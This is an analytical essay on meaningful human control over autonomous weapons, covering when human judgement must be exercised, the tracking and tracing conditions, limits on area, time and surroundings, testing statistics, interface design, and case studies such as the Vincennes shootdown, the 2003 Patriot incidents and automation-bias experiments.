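Human Rights Watch accepts that absolute control isn't necessary, but told the May 2025 meeting that "human control should be exercised at the time of attack, not long before". Its main example was proportionality, which requires the person using the weapon to determine whether the civilian harm would be excessive. The environment is complex and may change rapidly, so parameters become less useful the earlier someone sets them. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* similarly concludes that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control at the point of use.

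A judgement made in advance can account for some later facts. A planner can instruct the drone not to strike if anyone is walking within 50 metres of the truck, and the drone will apply that instruction while the planner is asleep. But this works only for facts that somebody foresaw and that the sensors can detect. If the mortar team sells the truck to a farmer, the truck looks the same from above. If the team runs out of ammunition at noon, the drone's camera won't show that either, but destroying the truck becomes less valuable, and a risk to bystanders that was acceptable in the morning may be excessive by the afternoon.

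An example with invented numbers shows how much the delay matters. Suppose events that would change the commander's mind happen at random near the village, about once every ten hours on average. The chance of at least one such event within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−t/10). That is less than 0.1% for a missile's half-minute flight, about 10% for an hour and about 91% for a day. On an empty stretch of sea, where such events might happen once in a thousand hours, the chance for a day is only about 2%. No one has measured these rates for a real valley, but a commander can often tell whether a place is more like the village or the sea.

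This supports Human Rights Watch's point about populated areas, but it doesn't give "the time of attack" a fixed length. If an attack begins at activation, as the ICRC says, a commander who releases the drone for an hour has made her judgement at the time of attack, even if the strike comes 59 minutes later. Human Rights Watch seems to want more, since it refers to "a specific attack". If that means each strike, somebody would have to assess the truck itself shortly before the drone hits it, which would rule out most uses of the drone in the valley. That requirement would also seem to rule out guns that shoot down rockets, which may have only seconds to fire.

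A Dutch approach takes the opposite position, that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise it as too permissive. They object more generally to applying one formula to every weapon and every use, and iPRAW's two defensive systems suggest they are right.

Sanders describes a compromise under Australia's approach, in which the army could build in or impose a measure that makes the weapon unavailable for strikes where nobody can adequately assess the military value and the danger to civilians. This is probably the best answer that supporters of early control have, but it requires them to concede a good deal. In a busy town, the military value and the danger may change every few minutes, so the measure, if properly applied, would often keep the drone on the ground.

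An early judgement can be better than a late one. Boardman and McNeish cite the philosopher Steven Umbrello, who considers control over design more stringent than control during use, because an operator who can intervene may not understand why the system is behaving as it is. An officer with eight seconds and a blurred picture may add less than a planner who spent a day studying the valley, but only the officer has a chance of seeing a bus that has arrived since then. Early judgement is enough where the important facts are stable or the weapon can detect them, but in other cases someone has to check the facts again.

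### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a test that doesn't depend on when a person acts. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for what they do if they act from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone who would have stopped on seeing a child in the road was responding to reasons, even if no child appeared.

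Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions that an autonomous system must meet to be under meaningful human control:

- **Tracking:** the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for its effects.

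One way to check tracking is to change a fact that matters and see whether the system's behaviour changes as it should. If the truck in the valley carries vegetables instead of a mortar, the commander has a strong reason not to attack it, but the drone attacks it anyway. The drone therefore fails to track her reasons, unless she has made sure that no vegetable trucks of that model are in the valley.

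A weapon can meet both conditions without direct control. In a hypothetical case, an officer at an army base in an empty desert, under closed airspace, switches on a system that shoots down rockets. For the next ten minutes, a broken link prevents anyone from watching the system, approving its shots or stopping it. It fires only at objects whose speed and path match a rocket that will land on the base, so it ignores rockets that will land in empty sand and anything that moves like an aircraft. The officer wants to protect the people on the base without endangering anybody else, and the shots track her reasons because the system responds to the facts that matter for this. The shots trace back to her because she has trained on the system, has seen the test results from similar deserts, knows where the debris will fall and accepts responsibility for switching it on.

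An operator in a command post might receive a proposed target every twenty seconds. He sees a map position and a green box, and presses a button to approve the strike. If the target were a truck, he would approve the strike whether it carried a mortar or vegetables, because his screen doesn't show the cargo. The software doesn't distinguish between the two either, so the arrangement fails the tracking condition.

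The arrangement also fails on tracing if nobody else understood it. The developers assumed that trained analysts would examine each target. The commander assumed that the developers had tested the software on local traffic, and the operator assumed that both had done their jobs. Someone pressed the button for every strike, but no one in the chain knew what the whole arrangement was likely to do. Boardman and McNeish call a role like the operator's "nominal human control", and warn that the person in it may serve as a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they could barely influence. An investigation might well find that the developers or the commander should have known better, which would be a reason to punish them but wouldn't mean that anyone had controlled the strikes.

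The two conditions help to show what is missing from McFarland's argument and from the demand for a person at the button. Software can make an attack reflect a commander's reasons, but it may leave out the ones that matter most, and having a person press a button may not make the attack reflect any. Deciding whose reasons count is harder. The engineer wanted a high test score, the commander wants the mortar destroyed, and the people in the village want to be left alone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote of moral reasons, so a drone wouldn't meet the tracking condition just by carrying out an order to bomb a market. But two decent officers may disagree about how much danger to the village is acceptable, and the condition doesn't specify which of them the drone should follow.

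The conditions also do not specify how reliably a weapon must respond. If the system in the desert mistook one aircraft in a thousand for a rocket, whether it still tracked the officer's reasons would depend partly on how many aircraft came near it. Closing the airspace can therefore increase her control as much as improving the software.

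## Which limits keep the remaining uncertainty within bounds?

Closing the airspace kept aircraft away from the weapon at the desert base, so the officer could gain control over it without changing it. The closure is a control measure, a concrete limit or procedure that makes a weapon's effects easier to anticipate or stop. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, divides such measures into three kinds: limits on the weapon, control over its surroundings, and supervision by people who can intervene.

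The experts who met in Stockholm to prepare the report disagreed about the law. Some thought better technology could eventually replace most of these measures. Others thought the law requires people to judge each attack in its context, however good the technology becomes. But both groups expected users to have at least some control of all three kinds. The report found no single combination that suits every case. If one kind of control is weak, the others have to be stricter so that the user can still be reasonably certain of the attack's effects.

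### Limits on the weapon

The commander who sends a drone into the valley can limit what it attacks, where and how long it searches, and how large an explosion it causes. She can also use a fail-safe that makes the drone stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or strays outside its boundary.

Limits on area and time reduce her uncertainty about where and when the drone will strike. A short time limit also makes it less likely that the facts behind her decision will change before the strike. Marking the school as a no-strike area should keep the drone away from it, provided that the map is right and the drone's position reading is accurate. A smaller warhead reduces the harm from a mistake, though it doesn't make one less likely.

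A limit on the type of target works best with objects that are military by nature. An incoming missile will still be a military objective in ten minutes. Boulanin and colleagues contrast this with a bridge, which may stop being a military objective while the weapon is still searching, so the user has to keep watching it. The truck in the valley is more like the bridge. Even with a tight boundary and a short time limit, the drone can't distinguish the mortar team's truck from a vegetable truck of the same model, or assess whether destroying it is worth the danger to people nearby. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits on the weapon alone would be enough in most modern fighting.

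### Control over the surroundings

A user can choose to use a weapon where there are no civilians, or try to keep civilians out. At sea and in the air, armed forces can declare an exclusion zone, warn ships and aircraft by radio, and enforce the zone. On land, they can put up barriers and signs or broadcast warnings. These measures help even when a drone's sensors can't reliably tell a truck carrying vegetables from one carrying a mortar, because there are fewer civilian trucks in the area to mistake for military ones.

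The remaining uncertainty is whether people will stay away. Armies fenced and marked minefields for decades, and Boulanin and colleagues conclude that this failed to reduce the risk to civilians. Signs may fall over, and a farmer who needs the field may ignore them. In a town, some people will be too old or ill to leave, and the enemy may prevent others from leaving. The weapon's user still has to consider anyone who remains, because a warning doesn't cancel the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

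The law also protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and removing civilians does not make them safer. A weapon that targets people could therefore attack unlawfully even in an area with no civilians. According to the report, people will probably have to supervise each use of such weapons, or even control them remotely.

### Supervision

Experts often say that a person is "in the loop" if the weapon can't attack until that person acts, and "on the loop" if the weapon can attack by itself while the person watches and can stop it. By the definition used here, only the second kind of weapon is autonomous.

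Supervision is the only one of the three measures that can deal with something nobody foresaw. If a wedding party arrives beside the truck, a boundary set an hour earlier won't help, but an operator with a video link may be able to call off the drone. The operator needs time, a working link and a display that shows what is happening. Boulanin and colleagues note that the delay between an operator's command and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. If the delay is five seconds, the operator can't stop a drone that has begun a four-second final dive.

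An enemy who jams the link removes this protection altogether. The report advises users to plan for losing it and to rely more on other limits, such as a narrower type of target and a fail-safe. A commander who would accept a search of the whole valley with an operator watching might accept a search of only one farm track without an operator.

Supervision also can't prevent unlawful attacks if the supervisor is willing to break the law. Russia has used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy can't jam, so their operators keep real-time control and can abort an attack. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* nevertheless concludes that Russia's use of drones in Ukraine has undermined compliance with IHL.

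### How area and time add up

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the three kinds of measure work together. Suppose that objects the weapon could mistake for targets appear at a rate of *L* per square kilometre per hour, and that the weapon wrongly strikes each one with probability *q*. If it searches an area *A* for a time *T*, it will make *L* × *A* × *T* × *q* wrongful strikes on average. If the objects appear independently of one another, and so do the mistakes, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is

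1 − e^(−*L* × *A* × *T* × *q*)

This formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events occur at a steady average rate. Engineers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology have used the same distribution for false targets. In *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, Kish, Jacques and Pachter modelled a munition that searches for stationary targets among false ones. In *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, Rosario (2007) worked out how the sensor's threshold should change during the search to give the best chance of attacking the real target.

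Let *L* be 0.5, so that one such object appears in each square kilometre every two hours, and let *q* be 0.01, or one mistake in a hundred. The table assumes that the weapon keeps searching for the whole period and doesn't run out of ammunition.

| Search | Wrongful strikes on average | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 km² for 6 hours | 0.6 | 45% |
| 20 km² for 1 hour | 0.1 | 10% |
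| 1 km² for 6 hours | 0.03 | 3% |
| 1 km² for 1 hour | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 20 km² for 6 hours, with barriers that keep out nine in ten of these objects | 0.06 | 6% |
| 20 km² for 6 hours, with a supervisor who stops half of the wrongful strikes | 0.3 | 26% |

Limits on the weapon reduce *A*, *T* or *q*, barriers reduce *L*, and a supervisor in effect reduces *q*. Because the formula multiplies the four quantities, a user can make up for a weakness in one with a stricter limit on another. An army can also cancel out an improvement in one by relaxing the limit on another. If engineers make the weapon ten times better at telling lorries apart, and commanders then let it search ten times the area, civilians in the larger area face as many wrongful strikes in total as before.

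The independence assumption often fails. Lorries travel in convoys, and a whole town may leave by road on the same morning. The first explosion may scatter the traffic or bring ambulances. An enemy who learns what the weapon is set to detect may park beside civilian vehicles, so using the weapon can itself raise *L*.

Mistakes also cluster when they have a common cause. Suppose the weapon makes no mistakes in clear weather but wrongly strikes one in ten of these objects in snow, and it snows on one day in ten. Its average error rate is still 1%. If it searches 20 square kilometres for six hours on randomly chosen days, only about 10% of the searches will include a wrongful strike, instead of 45%. But a search on a snowy day will almost certainly include a wrongful strike, and the average is six per search. A commander who launches in snow and relies on the 45% figure will badly underestimate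 the risk.

*L* is also hard to estimate. Kish and colleagues wrote that planners can get all their model's inputs from the sensor's specifications and from intelligence on the enemy's order of battle (a list of its units and equipment). Those sources may be good enough for estimating decoys, but an order of battle doesn't include civilian vehicles such as milk lorries. The formula also leaves out people standing near a genuine target, so the total danger to civilians is greater than the table suggests.

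### What testing can show

Testers have to estimate *q*, and they need many trials to show that a failure is rare. If a weapon fails with probability *p*, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this chance drops below 5% at 2,995 trials. Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

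One failure raises the requirement to more than 4,700 trials. A very reliable weapon may also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. Few weapons go through nearly that many trials. Even if all of the roughly 450 early test drops of the JDAM guided bomb had succeeded, they would have shown only that its failure rate was below about 1 in 150.

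To measure how often a weapon attacks the wrong thing, testers have to present it in each trial with something it might mistake for a target. Flying the weapon past the same parked lorry 3,000 times would prove very little. The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use, so testers who want the same assurance for snow, dusk and dust may need about 3,000 trials in each.

Even after a perfect result, *q* could be nearly 0.001. In a six-hour search of 20 square kilometres, the weapon would meet an average of 60 objects that it could mistake for targets, so the chance of a wrongful strike could be almost 6%. Over ten such searches, that chance could reach 45%.

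Boulanin and colleagues suggest using test results to decide how strict the other controls on the weapon need to be. They also want trials with the people who will operate it, because supervision that seemed adequate to the designers may not work in practice.

### A ship's gun and a munition over a town

Many warships carry a close-in gun, such as the American Phalanx, that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself. The table compares this gun, used on a ship in the open sea, with a hypothetical loitering munition that searches a town for army lorries.

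| Measure | Ship's gun in the open sea | Loitering munition over a town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of target | Incoming missiles, which are military by nature and move unlike most civilian objects | Lorries, some of which look like civilian ones |
| Area | A small zone around the ship | 20 square kilometres of streets |
| Time | The crew can limit how long it is active, and each engagement takes seconds | Six hours of searching |
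| Effects | Most rounds that miss fall into the sea | The warhead explodes in a street |
| Surroundings | The crew can warn ships and aircraft away and watch for them on radar | Nobody can reliably empty the town and keep it empty |
| Supervision | The crew can switch the gun off, but may have no time to check each target | An operator may have time to check each target, but only while the link works |
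| Testing | Testers can fire at practice targets in similar conditions at sea | Testers can't reproduce the town's traffic |

The gun is better than the munition on almost every measure except supervision of the individual shot. Its crew may have only seconds before a missile arrives, whereas the munition might circle a lorry for several minutes while somebody looks at it. People therefore accept the gun partly because it has a crew, but mainly because of what it shoots at and where, which leaves the crew few decisions to make in those seconds.

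Defensive weapons still make mistakes. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the American Patriot air defence system was involved in two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. The ship's gun would be more dangerous if the crew left it on in a busy harbour, with ferries and airliners passing close by. The munition would be easier to justify if it were searching far out at sea for a type of warship that no civilian vessel resembles.

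A commander could make the munition over the town much safer by limiting it to one street for ten minutes and having an operator choose every target. But she would then be using it as a remotely controlled missile that can wait, rather than as an autonomous weapon.

### A strict default with exceptions

If the same weapon can be acceptable at sea and unacceptable in a harbour, one rule for all weapons will be too strict for some uses or too lax for others. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a report for the robot arms committee, propose varying the required control with the weapon and its use. They adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from the most human control to the least:

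1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can override it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets within goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

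Levels 1 and 2 of human control are the default. A state may use a lower level of control only if other states have agreed to an exception for that type of weapon and use. Each exception would be an "if-then" rule. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part gives the level of control it needs.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would consider level 4 only for purely defensive weapons, such as the ship's gun. Level 3 might be enough for targets planners already know about, since the operator need only confirm that nothing important has changed. It might also be enough in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert, where the operator could still check whether anyone was surrendering. Loitering, swarming and decisions based on machine learning would count in favour of levels 1 and 2, because they make a weapon less predictable.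 Under these rules, a person would have to choose each lorry that the munition over the town attacked.

They reject level 5, even when the user sets a boundary and a time limit, unless the limits are so tight that each targeting decision clearly traces back to a person. A salvo of missiles that divides a particular line of tanks among themselves would qualify, because a person has already chosen the tanks. The commander's drone would not qualify, because limits of one hour and ten square kilometres are too loose to trace each decision to a person.

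Their borderline case is the British Brimstone missile, which can search for targets inside a "kill box" that its user has marked. The missile can't loiter, so the user must already believe that there are targets in the box. They still wouldn't exempt it, because the missile picks the target. They also point out that the Royal Air Force found that an earlier version, which had only this mode, was incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the air force urgently requested a modification that would let people select targets with a laser.

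The proposal's main attraction is that a state has to justify using less human control before it does so. If nobody knows how a new weapon will behave in a town, the default applies until someone shows that less control is enough. The weakness is that the levels are based mainly on when a person acts, which is only one of the things that made the ship's gun safer than the munition. The rocket defence system in the empty desert would drop to level 5 for the ten minutes its link was broken, although the officer understood it and had good reason to expect it to harm no civilians. The operator who approved a green box every twenty seconds would be at level 3, although he understood almost nothing.

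Amoroso and Tamburrini partly answer this by requiring proper training and software that can explain its suggestions in terms people understand. Boulanin and colleagues warn that weapons at levels 2 and 3 could effectively be autonomous ones "masquerading as remote-controlled systems" if people merely rubber-stamp the software's choices.

### Limits under military pressure

All these measures put an army at some disadvantage. If the commander shortens the search, she may not find the mortar, and if she insists on a video link, the enemy can stop the attack by jamming the link. Critics therefore object that armies will accept limits in peacetime and relax them when they are losing.

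Supervision requires a particularly large number of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who recommend one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. A hundred drones with one payload each would need 201 people, which few armies at war could spare. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* reports that armies in Ukraine may instead keep a human safeguard in name only, while targets appear faster than any operator can review them. In the earlier calculation, if a supervisor who had stopped half of the wrongful strikes now stopped almost none, the chance of at least one wrongful strike would rise from 26% towards 45% under the same official procedure.

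In the best-documented recent case, a small Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relies on a New York Times investigation, says the drone carried an experimental autonomous targeting system. The drone was heading for a petrol station when it hit a wall, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage from this and several other attacks, and believe they can prove that Russia lets software choose the final target. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, adds that the drone ran on an Nvidia minicomputer, which isn't sold in Russia but is available from resellers.

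These findings come from one side in the war, and the weapon may have hit a wall because of a steering error rather than a bad choice of target. The case also doesn't show that Russia relaxed a limit, since it may never have had one. But if the investigators are right, Russia tested an unproven weapon over a city, where it is hardest to predict what the weapon will encounter and nearly impossible to keep civilians away.

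Jamming has pushed both sides toward more autonomous drones. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), another summary of New York Times reporting, says that front-line units increasingly use drones that can complete an attack without human intervention at the final stage. If an operator has already picked the target, such a drone is closer to a homing missile than to a drone that searches an area for targets. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that fully autonomous warfare was still an aspiration and that human oversight remained critical in decisions to attack. Small Wars Journal (2026) described a Western model in which machines do more of the sensing and coordination but people make the final decision to use force. It suggested, based on a Ukrainian test, that this model may already be emerging, "even if in limited and contested form".

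The United States has been somewhat reluctant to accept outside limits. On 27 February 2026 the Department of Defense rejected conditions set by the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the department use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) calls this a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That goes somewhat further than the evidence. The decision shows that the department wouldn't let a supplier set this limit, but a department can refuse a supplier's conditions and still keep rules of its own.

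Pressure can also increase human control, as the Brimstone case shows. British forces in Afghanistan were fighting among civilians, and their own rules led them to demand more human control over the missile. In Ukraine, jamming creates pressure to reduce human control. The objection is therefore strongest in a war against a capable enemy, when an army has most to gain from letting its weapons search farther and longer without supervision.

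Limits set by hardware are harder to relax than limits set in software. A crew can change a software time limit between flights, but can't make a twenty-minute battery last six hours. A government can still order a bigger battery, which is one reason to write limits into international rules, as states tried to do in their 2026 draft. Inspectors would then need a way to check those limits. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that states might have to keep a record of every engagement and show it to a treaty body if there is good evidence of illegal use. The unit that launched a drone could keep a record of the area, time limit and target profile it had set, in case the drone's own log is lost in the strike.

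## What must the human-machine interface provide?

For a supervisor to be able to stop a wrongful strike, the human-machine interface (the displays, alerts and inputs) must show that something is wrong while the controls can still change the outcome. Puscas (2022), in the UNIDIR study *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that an interface lets people intervene when other forms of control fail or when events make the plan out of date.

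### What the operator has to see and do

According to Puscas, an interface must let the operator observe what the system is doing, predict how it will behave, and direct it. The ICRC adds that a supervisor needs enough time to intervene, without which these abilities are of little use.

Observing requires what engineers call "situation awareness": perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what will happen next, with each step building on the one before. Suppose the operator of the drone in the valley sees a truck and four people beside it. He understands what he sees if he can tell that they are loading crates of vegetables, and he can foresee trouble if he knows that the road leads past a school. A screen with only a map position and a green box doesn't help him do any of this. To judge the match, he would need the image itself, its age, the features that triggered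 the match, and some idea of what the sensors can't detect.

Showing the operator everything would not work either. Puscas describes studies of reconnaissance drones in which operators wanted to "fly the camera", so designers let them point the camera and left the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw to software. Hiding those details was sensible because nobody's judgement depended on them. But many specialists in this field object to the idea that a tidy display makes a complicated weapon simple, since it may only hide the complications until something goes wrong.

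The interface also has to carry out the operator's decision, and it matters a great deal what the system does if the operator does nothing. In semi-automatic mode, the American Patriot air defence system won't fire until a person authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. A person is watching in both modes, but if that person is confused or looks up too late, the system holds fire in the first mode and shoots in the second.

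### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the flight second by second from the ship's data tapes. The American military was investigating itself, but testimony from a second ship, the USS Sides, matched the tapes on the airliner's altitude and transponder code.

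The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport. The airliner was 27 minutes late, so it matched nothing on the ship's list of commercial flights. The table uses Greenwich time and nautical miles.

| Time | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew believed or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 06:47 | New aircraft 47 miles away, sending a code of the type civilian aircraft use | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
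| 06:50 | Same code, climbing through about 6,000 feet | A supervisor reported a military code, and word spread that it was an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | Climbing through 7,000 feet | The ship told its headquarters that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet, 20 miles away | The captain held his fire |
| 06:53 | About 11,000 feet, 15 to 16 miles away | The last radio warning went unanswered, and an operator soon began reporting that the aircraft was descending |
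| 06:54 | Above 12,000 feet, still climbing, at about 380 knots | The captain, told that it was diving and speeding up, fired |

The military code probably came from a different aircraft. To read a transponder, the supervisor selected an aircraft on his screen, and the equipment then received signals from that distance. This setting didn't follow the aircraft as it moved. He left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, and the equipment probably picked up a military aircraft parked at the airfield. Somebody then typed "F-14" beside the airliner's symbol on the large screen in front of the captain, which made one man's mistaken reading look like part of the tactical picture.

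The large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so operators had to read it from a small numerical display on their own consoles. The captain was watching the gunboats on his screen and relied on what his air warfare officer told him. That officer's console showed the correct, rising altitude, but he passed on the shouted reports of a descent without looking at it. He said afterwards that he had no reason to doubt the men who made the reports.

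Seven minutes passed between detection and firing, but the captain knew of a possible threat for only about three minutes and 40 seconds. He had perhaps 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and his decision. He was also directing a gun battle, with one gun jammed and the ship turning so sharply at 30 knots that books fell off the consoles.

The crew trusted one another's reports over the figures from Aegis, the ship's combat system, though people often cite the case as an example of excessive trust in a machine. The investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The airliner was climbing as it approached the ship, but an operator reported that it was descending. Navy doctors called in by the investigators thought he had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. Puscas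 blames a poor display and overconfidence in Aegis. The display was a problem, but the investigation doesn't really support the point about overconfidence. Puscas also wrongly describes the airliner as moving away from the ship.

The senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about whether correct information would have saved the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that the false altitude probably wasn't decisive, because the aircraft was unidentified, closing and silent. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Crist's view seems more likely, because the captain had already responded to evidence against a threat. He held fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no fighter radar from the aircraft. Even Crowe, who defended the captain, wanted the large screen to show whether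 an aircraft was climbing or descending. The investigators asked the navy to make the transponder reader follow the selected aircraft automatically.

Better screens could not have given the captain much more time. The aircraft covered about six nautical miles a minute, and he believed he had to fire at around ten miles, before an F-14 could attack. Waiting while the aircraft closed from 20 miles to 10 gained him about a minute and a half.

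### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, got no reply, and had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

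The symbol was wrong because the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered those from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The British board thought the criteria should have covered only the missiles Iraq might have. The aircraft didn't answer because its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of query. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the sky.

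The crew had also been trained to react fast and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the software to reclassify it. But as far as the board's account shows, nothing on the screen showed the crew that the symbol was provisional, and waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an American military news item, reports that Central Command found the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

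The army then added a safeguard, which contributed to the next accident. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an army psychologist who had worked on the system since the 1970s, describes what happened. Commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until somebody had taken a second look. Some days later, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only that they should prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it became ready. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor found and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

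Nothing could fire until the officer gave the order, so he had a kind of stop control. But he either didn't know what his order would do in that mode or forgot under pressure. An interface could have helped by showing the consequence at his station, for example that the batteries would fire as soon as they were ready. Hawley's broader complaint is that automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few chances for a person to influence an engagement once it had begun.

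An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. A December 2004 newspaper report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, says that the military investigation traced the accident to operators at two batteries. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, and that the crews did what the army had trained them to do. His account explains more, because two crews in the same short war made fatal mistakes with the same equipment and training, which suggests that replacing the individuals would not have helped much.

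The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that Patriot units in Iraq faced nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 friendly flights. The system was built for heavy missile attacks, in which nearly everything on the screen would be hostile. It wrongly shot at about one friendly flight in 20,000, but American units fired on only eleven occasions, so nearly one engagement in five was against a friendly aircraft. A crew would trust the symbol on the screen much more if they knew the first figure than if they knew the second.

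### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that prompted them when a gauge needed attention, and the rest had no aid. When the aid failed to give a prompt, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the other students on the same events. Many also followed the aid when it was wrong, even though gauges they knew to be fully reliable contradicted it.

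Experience doesn't necessarily prevent this. A year earlier, Mosier and colleagues had reported on a simulator study in which professional airline pilots received a false engine fire warning. The pilots had said beforehand that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire, yet all those who received it shut the engine down. About two thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that hadn't been there. The men on the Vincennes who remembered the airliner diving may have made a similar mistake, though in their case the machine's information was correct.

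Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) studied the question in a national security setting, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's described competence also affected the results.

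The experiment can't show that a short course on AI is worse than none, because Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew and did not assign them to training. People who have picked up a little knowledge of AI may differ from others in many ways. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake, whereas a Patriot operator has trained on one system and may die if he wrongly ignores a warning. The finding about described competence probably applies better to Patriot crews, since they had heard for years how good their system was.

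Long quiet periods make the problem worse. After the 2003 accidents, the general in charge of the army's air defence school asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Puscas reports that people can't sustain attention through such periods, and that the more reliable a system is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Designers have tried giving operators something to do, such as searching for particular objects or answering prompts to check the system's status. One engineer Puscas interviewed doubted that invented chores were enough and wanted operators to have meaningful tasks.

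### What a confidence score has to mean

The interface could reduce mistakes by showing how likely each identification is to be correct. If the Patriot screen had read "anti-radiation missile, 60%", the crew might have waited. But the percentage helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the software is right. For example, about nine in ten of the objects labelled "army lorry, 90%" should be army lorries.

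Calibration depends on what is in the area as well as on the software. The lorry-hunting weapon's matches were right 98% of the time on the test range, but only about a third of the time in the industrial district. With ten civilian lorries to each army one, the figure would be 83%. If engineers calibrate the score on the test range, the screen will show 98% wherever the weapon is used, and the operator won't be able to tell from the screen that the figure is wrong. Somebody has to estimate the local ratio of civilian to army lorries and correct the figure, or at least warn the operator that it no longer applies.

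An average can also hide poor performance in some conditions, as it did for the weapon that made all its mistakes in snow. A score of 90% may be accurate over a whole year, while in snow the system is right only slightly more than half the time. A drop of that size is plausible. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in February 2024 that soldiers of an American airborne corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, and the Pentagon's Maven software about 60%. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30%. Newer software is surely better, but an operator still needs to know which conditions its score covers.

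An interface might warn that the current scene is unlike anything in the tests. This is useful, but the warning comes from another piece of software that can also fail. The surest check is to compare past scores with what the targets turned out to be, which is often impossible in war because nobody inspects the wreckage. Some developers add dashboards that explain the software's reasoning. Puscas thinks these efforts matter but warns that they give operators another complicated thing to interpret.

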